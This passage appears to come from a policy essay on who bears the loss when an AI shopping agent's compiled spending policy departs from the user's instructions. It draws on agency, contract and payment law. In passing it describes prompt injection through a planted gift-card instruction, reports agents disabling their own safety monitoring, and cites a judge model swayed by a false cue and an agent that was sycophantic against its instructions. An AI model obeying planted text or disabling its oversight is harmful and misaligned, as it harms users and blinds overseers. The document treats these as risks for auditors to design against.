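| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

None of the questions concerned agents, but a model with the same tendency might read "close" in the provider's favour. Both versions of Claude that Wolters Kluwer compared showed a similar pattern, and the newer one sided with the platform more often.

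Other material in a model's context can also influence its reading. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which an AI judge examined a database migration, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When given one false cue from a supposed expert, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. A note that a purchase "passed all policy checks" could bias an interpreter in the same way, so the interpreter should read the instruction before seeing the policy.

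Most of these weaknesses also affect the compiled policy, because the compiler is usually a language model reading the same words. An adjudicator has time to ask several models the question in several wordings, and to send cases where the models disagree to a person. A compiler that must produce a policy while the user waits has less opportunity to do this.

### Judging a request after the result is known

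Hindsight is a more serious problem for relying on the user's words, because an adjudicator interprets them knowing how the purchase turned out, while the policy was compiled beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect of hindsight on judgments of negligence. One group decided whether a city should hire people to tend a bridge over the coming winter, given the risk of a flood. Two other groups learned that a flood had happened and decided whether the city should have hired the bridge tenders. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the people looking ahead favored hiring, compared with 56.9% of those looking back.

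*Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which knowing the outcome affected how professional judges assessed negligence in a criminal case. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, found that people let luck influence their judgment of someone's effort even when they could see exactly how much effort the person had made. The bias persisted when neutral third parties made the judgment.

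Hindsight may distort the reading of a sentence less than it distorts the judgments of care and effort that these experiments tested. It could still matter in a borderline case. If a pillar blocked the buyer's view from the fifth row, an adjudicator might be tempted to decide that the fifth row was never "close".

The dispute process can hide the result from whoever interprets the user's words. A reader could mark which of several possible purchases the instruction allows, without knowing which one the agent made or how it turned out. This is easier than in a negligence trial, where the jury almost inevitably learns of the accident. *Hindsight Evidence* counters that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. If 30 buyers who used the same agent complained about their view, an auditor would have good reason to examine how the compiler handles "close". The complaints would help her choose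 which purchases to check, but wouldn't show what any one buyer had asked for.

### Gaps, changes of mind and planted text

Instructions leave most things out, and interpreters can misread the silence. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested three models, each on 580 pairs of contract and scenario. When the contract had no clause about a scenario, the models often treated the silence as a reason to deny the claim. Agents can also treat silence as permission. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

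Someone who thinks the user's words should govern can reply that they govern only what they cover, and that the task usually suggests how much freedom the agent has beyond that. Pochampally gives the example of a user who says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do this. Deleting it permanently is much harder to justify, although the request mentions neither option. An agent that is unsure can ask, and the user's answer becomes part of the instruction.

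The compiler can also mark a gap instead of filling it. Sharma and Hevner (2026), in *Careful Policy Interpretation with RAG*, designed a system that turns organisations' documents into rules and marks what is uncertain. An agent or a person would still have to settle each marked point before buying anything. If nobody does and the user's words give no guidance, the policy's defaults may be the only answer anyone fixed in advance.

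Users also change their minds partway through a conversation. In this invented exchange, the ticket buyer adds a third person:

| Time | Event | Effect on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The user asks for two tickets close to the stage, for no more than $1,000 | Sets the original terms |
| 9:20 | She writes, "Make it three, my brother's coming" | Changes the quantity, but may or may not raise the cap |
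| 9:45 | The agent buys three good seats for $1,410 | None |
| 10:10 | She writes, "I said a thousand!" | None, because the agent has already bought the tickets |

A sensible rule is that a later message replaces an earlier one only where they conflict, so the wish to be near the stage survives. It is harder to tell which cap she meant. A total of $1,000 would exclude this purchase, while $500 a ticket would allow up to $1,500. Her last message is evidence of what she meant, but she wrote it while looking at the bill. The agent should have asked her. The compiled policy would contain only one of the two caps and wouldn't show that there had been a choice.

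A words-first audit therefore needs the whole sequence of messages with their times. It also needs the agent's questions, because a reply like "yes, that's fine" can't be understood without the question it answers. Clinical documents have a similar problem. HL7 lets authors mark the words they have inserted or deleted since the previous version, but a reader who wants the full history still needs the earlier versions.

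Planted text is a greater danger. An agent reads emails and web pages alongside the user's messages, and an attacker can hide a sentence such as "the user also wants a $500 gift card" in any of them. If the log doesn't record who wrote what, an adjudicator could mistake that sentence for the user's own. Words should therefore govern only where the record shows that the user wrote them. HL7's format can name a different author for a single section or entry, or mark the author as unknown.

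Sometimes a user's instruction refers to text that someone else wrote, such as a bill she asks the agent to pay. When a clinician authenticates a document, HL7 doesn't treat that as covering outside material the document refers to. By the same logic, a request to pay a bill authorises that payment but doesn't make every sentence in the bill the user's instruction. The agent may still have to take the account number from the bill, and if the bill is forged, no one could tell from the user's words.

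A thief who takes over the user's account poses a different problem, because the thief's messages would appear to come from the user. The log would contain a clear instruction that she never gave, and a rule that put the logged words first would favour the thief. A spending cap she had approved earlier, through a device the thief couldn't use, would still limit the loss.

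## Rules that give both records force

A spending cap in the policy can limit how much an account thief takes, but only the user's message shows what was wrong with purchase B, the back-row tickets. An adjudicator may do better with a rule that uses both records, because each can reveal mistakes that the other does not.

There are at least five ways to combine the two records. As before, P is what the policy permits and W is what the user's words permit.

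| Rule | When an action is authorised | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Double permission | It is in both P and W | The action, the policy and the instruction, every time |
| Presumption for the policy | It is in P, unless the words clearly contradict the policy on the disputed point, in which case the words decide that point | The action and the policy, plus the instruction if anyone objects |
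| Split by party | For an outsider who relied on the policy, it is in P; between the user and the agent provider, it is in W | The instruction, and the exact policy each outsider received |
| Split by term | It satisfies every typed constraint, and satisfies the words on every term that has no typed constraint | Both records, the constraint definitions in force at the time, and a link from each constraint to the phrase behind it |
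| Equal authenticity | It fits a meaning that both records share or, failing that, the meaning that best reconciles them | Both records, the surrounding conversation, and proof that the user accepted both |

The presumption takes the least work to apply. An adjudicator needs the instruction only when a purchase leads to a complaint, and most never do, although someone must have kept the instruction. Double permission takes the most work because a person or a model has to interpret the instruction for every action. That interpretation has to happen before the agent pays if it is to prevent a bad purchase.

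A provider could also set a rule in advance in its terms. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, addresses a similar choice for contracts written partly or wholly in code in *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021). According to Mishcon de Reya's *New Year* (2022), a law firm's summary, the Commission encourages parties to state whether the code or the prose takes precedence. Macfarlanes' *English law, how smart!*, from another firm, lists who bears the risk of coding errors as a second point to settle. Consumers need more protection than businesses. Castle (2022), in *Smart Contracts*, warns that a business that doesn't explain its code to consumers in plain language may fail the transparency test in the UK's Consumer Rights Act.

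### Purchases A to D under each rule

The ticket policy left out the user's wish to be near the stage and added a seller. In the table, the agent completed purchases A and B, while the checking software blocked C and D. After the block on C, the user got no tickets. She still has her message, but the seller saw only the mandate.

A rule about authorisation doesn't settle who pays, so the table also relies on an assumption about losses. The agent provider bears the loss if its agent made a purchase that the rule doesn't authorise, or missed one that it does. The user bears any other loss, and the seller keeps its money.

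| Rule | A: near the stage, $940 | B: back row, $360 | C: near the stage, $980, another seller | D: back row, $1,150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | Authorised; no loss | Authorised; user bears the loss | Not authorised; user bears the loss | Not authorised; no loss |
| Words only | Authorised; no loss | Not authorised; provider bears the loss | Authorised; provider bears the loss | Not authorised; no loss |
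| Double permission | Authorised; no loss | Not authorised; provider bears the loss | Not authorised; user bears the loss | Not authorised; no loss |
| Presumption for the policy | Authorised; no loss | Not authorised; provider bears the loss | Not authorised; user bears the loss | Not authorised; no loss |
| Split by party | Authorised; no loss | Authorised as far as the seller is concerned, but not between user and provider; provider bears the loss | Not authorised as far as outsiders are concerned, but authorised between user and provider; provider bears the loss | Not authorised; no loss |
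| Split by term | Authorised; no loss | Not authorised; provider bears the loss | Not authorised; user bears the loss | Not authorised; no loss |
| Equal authenticity | Authorised; no loss | Not authorised; provider bears the loss | Probably not authorised; user probably bears the loss | Not authorised; no loss |

The records agree about A and D, so every rule gives the same answer. If D had gone through, no rule would excuse whoever failed to run the check.

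For purchase B, the policy-only rule gives a different result from all the others. The provider pays under all five combined rules, but for different reasons. B fails double permission because it is outside W. The presumption is rebutted because "close to the main stage" contradicts a policy that allows any seats. Under the split by party, the user's instruction governs because she is complaining to her own provider. Under the split by term, the provider pays because no constraint measures distance from the stage, although a provider could dispute this. Equal authenticity permits only seats allowed by both records, and those are near the stage.

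The combined rules can give different results for purchase C. The purchase is outside P, so double permission supports blocking it. The split by term also supports the block, because the seller has its own typed constraint. The presumption probably holds too, because the user never mentioned sellers, so nothing in her message contradicts the policy's choice, and she approved a screen that displayed it. An adjudicator could instead hold that the user's words contradict the policy whenever they would allow something it forbids, but the presumption would then give almost the same results as the words-only rule.

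Most of the combined rules therefore hold the provider responsible for a wish that its compiler dropped, but not for a limit that it added. This is partly fair, since only the added limit appeared on the approval screen. But she may still lose money from C. If similar seats cost $1,300 the next day, she would pay $320 more because of a limit she never asked for.

### Requiring both records to permit the action

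Double permission gives the user two separate protections: the policy's cap still restrains a thief, and her words stop purchase B.

The agent gets less done under this rule, because an error in either record is enough to block a good purchase. Suppose the policy lets through 90% of the purchases that users would want, and an interpreter of the words then lets through 95% of those. Only 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% pass both checks, so the agent misses about one suitable purchase in seven. Vagueness at the edge of W blocks more, because an interpreter that must be sure before it permits anything will also reject seats in the middle of the arena, which many users would have accepted.

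The agent could ask the user whenever the records disagree. That would work for booking a refundable hotel room for next month, but concert tickets may sell out before she looks at her phone. Double permission therefore fits best when the action can wait and is hard to undo, such as making a large bank transfer or permanently deleting files.

It also works poorly for old purchases. Once the provider has deleted a conversation, nobody can show that its words permitted the purchase, so a strict auditor would have to fail even purchase A.

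### Presuming that the policy is right

The presumption in favour of the policy works like the one for the US Code, which readers may trust until someone shows that it differs from the acts behind it. American law on cheques and promissory notes resolves contradictions more mechanically. Under the standard text, given in the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-114*, typewritten terms prevail over printed ones, handwritten terms prevail over both, and words prevail over numbers.

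The first part of that ranking may exist because a printer prepares the same form for thousands of customers, whereas someone who writes on a cheque by hand is thinking about that payment. Likewise, a user's message concerns one purchase, while a compiler handles everyone's purchases. The section covers only contradictory terms, so an unaltered printed term still applies. By analogy, the user's words would override the policy on seats but leave the named seller in place, which is how the presumption treats B and C.

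Adams Drafting's *Using Words or Digits to Express Numbers* (2025) describes a Delaware case about a licence that gave a company "fifteen (30) days" to cure a default. The court chose fifteen, reasoning that drafting errors are less likely in words than in figures. The confusion of dollars and cents in AP2 carries a similar risk.

A fixed ranking is quick, but it can exclude the evidence that would explain the mistake. Adams Drafting's *The Texas Court of Appeals on Words-and-Digits Inconsistency* discusses a loan document that gave the principal as $1,007,000 in words and as a different sum in digits. The court followed the words and refused to consider evidence from outside the document. An adjudicator who treated an agent's mandate this way would not consider the conversation behind it.

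The result of a presumption depends heavily on who must prove what. Suppose 100 buyers complain that the agent ignored a request about seats, 70 of them are telling the truth, and the provider has deleted every conversation. All 100 lose if they must prove what they asked for, but if the provider must prove that its policy was faithful, all 100 win, including the 30 who never mentioned seats. The provider could have avoided the second result by keeping the messages, so it seems reasonable for the policy to lose its presumption when the provider can't produce the instruction, unless the user asked for the deletion or waited too long to complain.

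Adjudicators also have to decide what counts as a clear contradiction. For example, tickets in row 15 of a 40-row arena may or may not be close. The user loses every such case if the standard is demanding, but the policy has little advantage if it is lax. Adjudicators can partly test whether a contradiction is clear by checking whether several interpreters agree. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to translate privacy policies into a formal model, then audits AI agents against it. Agreement among the language models can drop when the wording is ambiguous or fits the formal model poorly. A similar split over row 15 would suggest that the contradiction isn't clear. Agreement would be weaker evidence that it is clear, because language models tend to share the same assumptions.

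### Treating outsiders and the user separately

Which record governs depends on the party, following the law on misdirected bank transfers, which treats the receiving bank differently from the sender's own bank. The seller therefore keeps the payment for purchase B, while the provider is accountable to the user under her original instruction.

Ian Grigg's Ricardian contract provides another argument from reliance. Grigg began work on it in 1995 to describe bonds and currencies that people could issue and trade over the internet. It is one signed document with legal prose for people and values for programs, and each payment record includes a short code that identifies that exact document. Grigg argues in *The Ricardian Contract* that an issuer will find it hard to disown the document after other people have spent time and money relying on it. The code also prevents the stronger party from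 quietly changing the terms.

But someone who holds a Ricardian instrument should have the whole document, including the prose, whereas an AP2 seller normally sees only the constraints. Putting the user's words in the mandate therefore involves a trade-off, because a seller that received "close to the main stage" along with an order for the back row could no longer claim that it had seen only the policy.

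The main weakness of the split is that the provider may have to pay whichever way its compiler errs. For purchase B, the seller keeps $360 and the provider refunds the user. For purchase C, the provider owes the user compensation if its agent follows the policy. If the agent ignored the policy and bought the tickets, a payment company that had relied on the seller limit could complain instead.

Suppose the provider earns a 2% commission, or $7.20 on a $360 sale. One full refund then cancels the commission on 50 such sales, and the provider loses money if it fully refunds more than 2% of its purchases, even before its other costs. Requiring the user to return the tickets would reduce the cost, since the provider could resell them, and would stop her from attending the concert after getting a refund.

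A shop that runs its own shopping agent is both the seller and the agent provider, and it has the customer's words on its own servers. It shouldn't get the protection given to an outsider just because its payment department saw only the mandate.

### Dividing the purchase by term

Under the split by term, the compiled policy governs the price and the original instruction governs the view of the stage. Stone's dispute protocol similarly sends some claims to code and others to arbitrators.

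For a coded contract, an English judge must similarly determine whether the parties intended the code to define their obligations or only to implement them, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (2019). If the code only implements an agreement, its behaviour does not affect what the parties agreed, though it may show that the software failed to carry out the agreement. Macfarlanes' summary of the Law Commission's checklist notes that a contract's form can vary from one obligation to another. One contract could therefore define the price in code and the quality in prose.

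The split by term would let a typed constraint prevail even when it is wrong. If a mix-up of dollars and cents produced a $10 cap, that figure would override the user's "$1000". The Law Commission's approach to code would help somewhat. It would interpret a coded term as a "reasonable coder" would, meaning a reasonable person who understands the programming language. In its example, a program should send 10 units of a cryptocurrency every week, but after an unforeseen upgrade it sends five. The payer might argue that he owed only whatever the program sent, but a reasonable coder could answer that the code appeared to instruct the computer to send 10.

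A reasonable coder might also recognise a $10 cap on two concert tickets as a mistake about units. But no coder could infer the stage from the ticket policy, because nothing in the policy refers to it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* raises two further objections: a coder would naturally run the code first, which would influence their interpretation, and the test is not ready for AI-generated code. The second applies to most compiled policies, since a language model usually writes them.

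The parties will also argue about which terms the policy covers. The ticket policy requires two tickets for the date "in any seats". The provider could say that this constraint covers seating and permits the back row, while the user could say that it covers only the number of tickets and the date. If the provider wins, purchase B becomes authorised and the user bears the loss. The parties would have the same dispute over AP2's list of acceptable ticket codes if the agent had listed every seat in the arena.

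An adjudicator could adopt a rule that a constraint prevails over the instruction only if it came from a phrase in the instruction. The phrase "close to the main stage" produced no constraint, so the instruction would govern in B. But the seller limit didn't come from any phrase, so the instruction would also govern in C, and the loss in C would move from the user to the provider.

Grigg's *Why the Ricardian Contract Came About* suggests a tidier design, in which legal prose forms the core of the document and simple markup lets a program extract a few important values. An agent could similarly mark "2 tickets" and "$1000" in the user's own sentence and leave the rest unmarked, so that anyone could see which of her terms the policy covered. Users would still need to check the marks, and a seller added to the policy would have to appear separately because the user's sentence doesn't mention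 one.

Without a visible boundary between typed terms and the rest, the compiler determines which terms count as typed. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for in-car assistants that compiles rules such as closing any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. If the software can't validate the details of the required action, it drops the executable version and keeps the rule as advice. This is a sensible way to avoid invalid commands, but if the two records govern different terms, a validation failure would put the rule under the original instruction instead of the compiled policy, and the user might never know.

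The split would also save adjudicators less interpretation than it appears to. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a conversational agent's behaviour with its written instructions. In one of its two studies, 72% of replies kept to a two-sentence limit, and 98% of sessions had the scripted ending. The agent was also instructed not to be overly agreeable, but it validated what users said in 51.7% of its turns. Some validation may have been appropriate, so that figure isn't a failure rate. If shopping agents behave similarly, many disputes will concern the terms that have no typed constraint.

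### Reading both records as one text

States often sign treaties in several languages, and Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the rules for when the versions differ. Each authentic text has equal authority unless the treaty or the parties give one of them priority. An interpreter starts by presuming that a term means the same in every text. If the texts appear to differ, the interpreter considers the usual meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose, and can turn to the drafting history if the meaning is still unclear. If the difference remains, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

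In the *Elettronica Sicula* case, a chamber of the International Court of Justice had to compare the English and Italian texts of a treaty between the United States and Italy. The English text protected "interests", while the Italian referred to "diritti reali", or real rights, a narrower idea. The chamber chose real rights, which fell within the possible meanings of the English word, even though it thought the broad American reading fitted the treaty's general purpose better.

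The same method would reject purchase B, because "any seats" includes seats near the stage, so the two records share that narrower meaning. It would also reject purchase C, because a request that doesn't name a seller is compatible with buying from the one the policy names. If the interpreter always takes the narrower term, equal authenticity leads to the same results as double permission and blocks the same useful purchases.

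However, a shared meaning can be broad. In a dispute over Canadian softwood lumber, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body compared the English "goods" with the French "biens" and the Spanish "bienes", and read the English word broadly to match the other two. An adjudicator who read the ticket buyer's words as broadly could treat the named seller as a suggestion, because the limit did nothing to help her see the concert. The table therefore lists C as only probably unauthorised.

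A compiled policy may not deserve equal standing with the original instruction. Under Article 33, a translation is authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. Canadian courts give the English and French versions of federal statutes equal authority even when one is plainly a translation of the other, but the constitution requires Parliament to publish both. A provider that wanted the same standing for its policy would have to display it beside the user's request and ask her to accept both.

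In a closer example from English law, a computer read one part of a document and people read the rest. A taxpayer named Tooth entered an employment loss in the box for partnership losses and explained this in a free-text space on the same return. The tax authority's computers could read the boxes but not the explanation, and the authority argued that each box should stand alone. As the Law Commission recounts, the UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2021 and read the return as a whole. The recipient's choice to read an English document by machine "cannot alter its meaning".

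The court made an exception for documents in computer language. An amount field in a mandate looks more like a box on a tax form, while a rule in Cedar looks more like code, so the decision might help with the amount field but not the Cedar rule. Castle notes that when a contract is half prose and half code, a court may have to consider both halves and decide which has priority. The first step is therefore to read the two together, but that may not settle the dispute.

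Interpreters' habits also undermine equality. The commentary in the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 37* observes that courts and tribunals often favour the clearer text, or the one in the language they know best. A compiled policy will nearly always be clearer than a message about seats. An engineer may also find the policy easier to use, while a consumer arbitrator may prefer the message.

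Martino says in *Determining Indeterminacy* that Article 33 provides a "mere veneer of certainty". Condon finds in *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports* that WTO practice departs significantly from the article's rules. If specialist trade tribunals don't follow those rules closely, someone deciding a $360 ticket dispute is unlikely to follow them more closely.

### An order of steps for an auditor

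The steps below combine these rules and precedents, but no court, payment network or standards body has adopted them. They protect outsiders who relied on the policy. Between the user and the provider, the policy is presumed correct unless the provider can't produce the user's original words. Routine cases are then easy to settle, and the user can still prove that the compiler left out something she asked for. She will usually have to accept an added limit that she saw and approved, which a strict split by party would not require.

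1. **Collect the records.** Obtain the purchase or refusal, the policy that each party received, and the versions of the format and checking software. Collect the user's messages with their times, along with the agent's questions. If anything is missing, find out who should have kept it.
2. **Establish who wrote what.** Separate the user's messages from the agent's restatement and from emails or web pages that the agent read. Look for signs that someone else was using the account.
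3. **Check the action against the policy.** If a forbidden purchase went through, identify the company that failed to stop it. If the software blocked an action, confirm that the policy really required the block.
4. **Interpret the instruction blind.** Give the conversation to a reader who doesn't know the policy or the outcome. Ask the reader to mark several possible purchases, including the real one, as allowed, forbidden or doubtful. Use a second reader for doubtful cases.
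5. **Translate the policy back into plain language.** Palumbo and colleagues have a model describe each rule without seeing the requirement behind it, and then compare the description with that requirement. This reduces the risk that the model will repeat what the rule was supposed to mean. They also number the requirements first, which makes an omission easier to find.
6. **List the differences.** For each one, record whether the compiler omitted, added or changed something, and whether the approval screen showed it. The ticket policy would have two entries: a missing stage that the screen couldn't show, and an added seller that it did.
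7. **Decide the outsider's position.** Let a seller or bank rely on the policy unless it knew of the conflict or is also the agent provider. The seller in purchase B keeps its $360.
8. **Decide between the user and the provider.** Apply any fair agreement about precedence that the user could understand. Otherwise, follow the policy unless the words clearly contradict it. If the provider should have kept the words and can't produce them, accept the user's account if it is plausible. For purchase B, the provider refunds the user when she returns the tickets. For purchase C, she has no claim unless she had asked for a different seller or said that any would do.
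9. **Look for the same error elsewhere.** Search other instructions for wishes that the compiler may have handled in the same way, including requests that ended without a purchase. Correct the compiler, then run the old instructions through it again to see which policies change.

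## How payment disputes and contract law treat a mismatch between words and policy

An auditor can choose her own order of steps, but a bank or a court has to apply existing law. That law already covers people who buy the wrong thing for someone else. Most of it predates software that could interpret a request, so applying it to purchase B, the back-row pair for $360, takes some guesswork.

### What a human assistant could have bought

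Agency law governs people and companies, called agents, that act for someone else, called the principal. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency exists only if the principal agrees that the agent will act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has *actual authority* when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wants him to take the action. Section 2.02, quoted in Open Casebook, also covers actions that her words only imply and steps he needs to take to achieve her objectives, based on what he reasonably understood when he decided how to act.

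Under section 2.03, *apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

If the ticket buyer had sent her message to a human assistant, he would have had no actual authority for purchase B, because he couldn't reasonably have believed that she wanted the back row. He would have had actual authority for purchase C, the good seats from another company, because she never named a seller. The test for actual authority therefore comes close to letting her words govern, read in light of her purpose.

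If she had told the box office that her assistant would choose the seats, the box office could probably hold her to purchase B under apparent authority. She could then try to recover the money from the assistant for exceeding his instructions. Together, apparent authority and the assistant's liability to her produce much the same result as the split by party.

With mandates, it matters who gave the seller reason to believe the agent had authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from what the alleged agent did. A mandate that the ticket buyer signed on her own phone is her act, and a seller can fairly rely on it. In Google's tutorial, the agent signs the mandate with its own key, so the seller would need something else from the buyer, such as proof that she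 had registered the agent with her bank.

### Whose understanding counts when the agent is software

Kleinberger (2011) writes that a machine or computer program can't be an agent in law, even when it acts as an intermediary. The reason, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that a language model has no legal personality and can't agree to anything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticizes legal scholars for nevertheless applying a "duck test", treating software as an agent because it looks and acts like one.

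Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably understood, but when the agent is software, it is not obvious whose understanding counts. One approach treats the software as the user's tool. Under that approach, the ticket buyer bought the back-row seats herself, using a bad tool, and nobody exceeded any authority.

Another approach treats the agent provider as the legal agent, since a company can be one. The provider received the user's message, and its compiler's interpretation would count as the provider's own understanding. A court could then ask whether that interpretation was reasonable, and ignoring the stage was unreasonable. This approach is much better for the user, but the provider may argue that it only supplied software and never agreed to act for her.

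The choice also affects what the provider owes her. A human agent owes his principal loyalty and care, and she can sue him for breaching those duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the duties must be placed elsewhere when the agent is software, and suggests the organisation that deploys the agent as one possibility. For a consumer's shopping agent, that would most naturally be the provider.

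Legal writers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a Canadian small-claims tribunal. The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* recounts, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) takes the case as a sign that companies may be held responsible for what their AI agents do.

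The case is only a partial precedent for purchase B. Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline to a customer, while a shopping agent deals with a seller for the user. The case would help the ticket buyer most if the agent's restatement had promised seats near the stage, and less if the provider's software told her nothing false but did not mention the stage.

### Contracts that software makes

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, programs acting for the two sides can form a contract even if no person saw or reviewed what they did. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machines. The ticket buyer therefore can't escape purchase B just because she never saw the seats.

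Section 10 deals with changes and errors that occur while the parties exchange electronic records.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The parties agreed on a procedure to catch errors, only one of them followed it, and it would have caught this error | The party that followed the procedure may undo the effect of the error |
| A person slips up while dealing with the other side's software, which gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error | She may undo it if she promptly reports it, returns what she received and has had no benefit from it |
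| Any other change or error | The law of mistake and the parties' contract decide |

The official comment gives the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets, but whose own computer system changes the order to 1,000. A compiler that turns "close to the main stage" into "any seats" makes a similar change. The protection in the second row covers only a person's own mistakes, so it doesn't help the ticket buyer, who made none. Even a buyer who had mistyped the number of tickets could lose this protection if a confirmation screen showed her the number before the purchase.

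The first row would help her only if she and the seller had agreed on a suitable check. For example, if the seller had promised to send the seat numbers to her phone before charging her and then skipped that step, she could undo the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes that a verifiable chain of authority could serve as the agreed procedure. But purchase B would pass a chain that verified only signatures and limits, because nobody tampered with the policy after the compiler wrote it.

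Under the law of mistake, American courts are most willing to release a party from a contract because of a mistake on her own side when the other party had reason to know about it, but a seller that saw only the constraints had no reason to know.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), drafted by the UN's commercial law body, UNCITRAL, reaches a similar result. The UN General Assembly endorsed it that December, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that. Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect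 it. The ticket buyer would probably meet the first condition, but she would fail the second if the seller didn't have her message.

The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on "digital assistants" in April 2025. These aren't law either, but they are more favorable to consumers. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes two of them. Article 6 requires the supplier to let the consumer confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when those actions depart from reasonable expectations. The buyer in purchase B could argue that she asked for seats near the stage and reasonably expected them, so the contract shouldn't bind her.

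The seller might then lose a sale that followed the mandate exactly. The law professor Sophia Tang raised this concern about fairness to traders at the webinar. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some of the rules might be too rigid and discourage innovation.

### Settings, objectives and the word "or"

The European Law Institute's newer *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) comes closest to addressing the mismatch directly. It offers clauses that two businesses can put in a contract before their software starts trading. The May 2026 version, a working draft that the institute hasn't approved, lets the parties agree that "unexpected outcomes" won't bind the business whose system produced them, and it gives three definitions of that term to choose from.

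| An outcome is unexpected if it... | Purchase B, if both sides were businesses |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Probably expected, if the contract simply allowed the system to buy tickets |
| Was not one the parties could reasonably expect | Depends on what each side knew, including whether the seller had seen the request |
| Deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set | Fits the parameters but misses the objective |

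The third definition refers to both parameters and objectives, joined by "or". If the parameters are the compiled policy and the objectives are what the user asked for, this wording suggests that departing from either one is enough. The buyer would then win based on her original instruction. But the drafters call this definition a technological benchmark and say it applies only where the user can technically set parameters or objectives. The seller could reply that a user can't set an objective if the system has no field for it.

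Some versions of the clause also require the buyer to give prompt notice that she rejects the outcome, and in one version she stays bound if she waits too long. This sensibly protects a seller who could still resell the seats before the concert.

### When a payment counts as unauthorised in the United States

A valid contract doesn't determine what the bank must do. In payment law, "unauthorised" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, where people often use it for any charge they didn't want. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* predicts that consumers will use the word for purchases an agent made after misunderstanding what they wanted, while the bank and the seller see a valid order.

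In the US, Regulation E defines the term for debit cards and bank transfers, and Regulation Z defines it for credit cards. The details below come from *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, a company that helps sellers contest card disputes.

| | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
|---|---|---|
| A payment is unauthorised if | Someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority, and the consumer got no benefit | Someone used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit |
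| The most the consumer can lose | $50 if she reports within two business days, then up to $500, with no limit on later transfers if she misses the 60-day statement window | $50, or the amount taken before she told the card issuer if that is less |

Regulation E doesn't mention apparent authority, but it is less generous to consumers than that omission suggests. Under its official interpretation, a consumer who gives a card or code to a relative or colleague is fully liable for transfers that exceed the limits she set, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) interprets the law the same way for agents, so that once a consumer hands over her credentials, a payment is presumptively authorised even if she never intended what the agent did.

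If that reading is right, the bank doesn't need to rely on either the user's words or the compiled policy. Purchase D, the back-row pair for $1,150, broke both the user's limit and the compiled one. If it had gone through on a debit card, the bank could still say that she gave the agent access to her account. The limits would matter only in her dispute with whoever failed to enforce them.

The reading may be wrong, because the interpretation describes a person and it is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as one. Chargeflow reports that the law firm Fenwick and the Consumer Bankers Association have raised this question. When Chargeflow checked in November 2026, it found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible. It also describes Regulation Z's apparent-authority test as untested for AI agents. No court appears to have ruled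 on a purchase like B.

Regulation E also lets consumers dispute "errors", which include an incorrect transfer (Dickinson Bradshaw, *New Reg E Liability*, 2026). Purchase B is hard to fit into that category. The bank sent exactly $360 to the company named in the order, so the mistake was in the order rather than the transfer.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that if an agent ordered the wrong item, Regulation E would deny consumers the dispute rights they have for every other electronic transaction. This overstates the difference, because someone who orders the wrong item by hand on a debit card has authorised the payment too, and Regulation E doesn't refund her. The think tank has a stronger case for asking the regulator to update the rule, since nobody can currently tell users of agents what their rights are.

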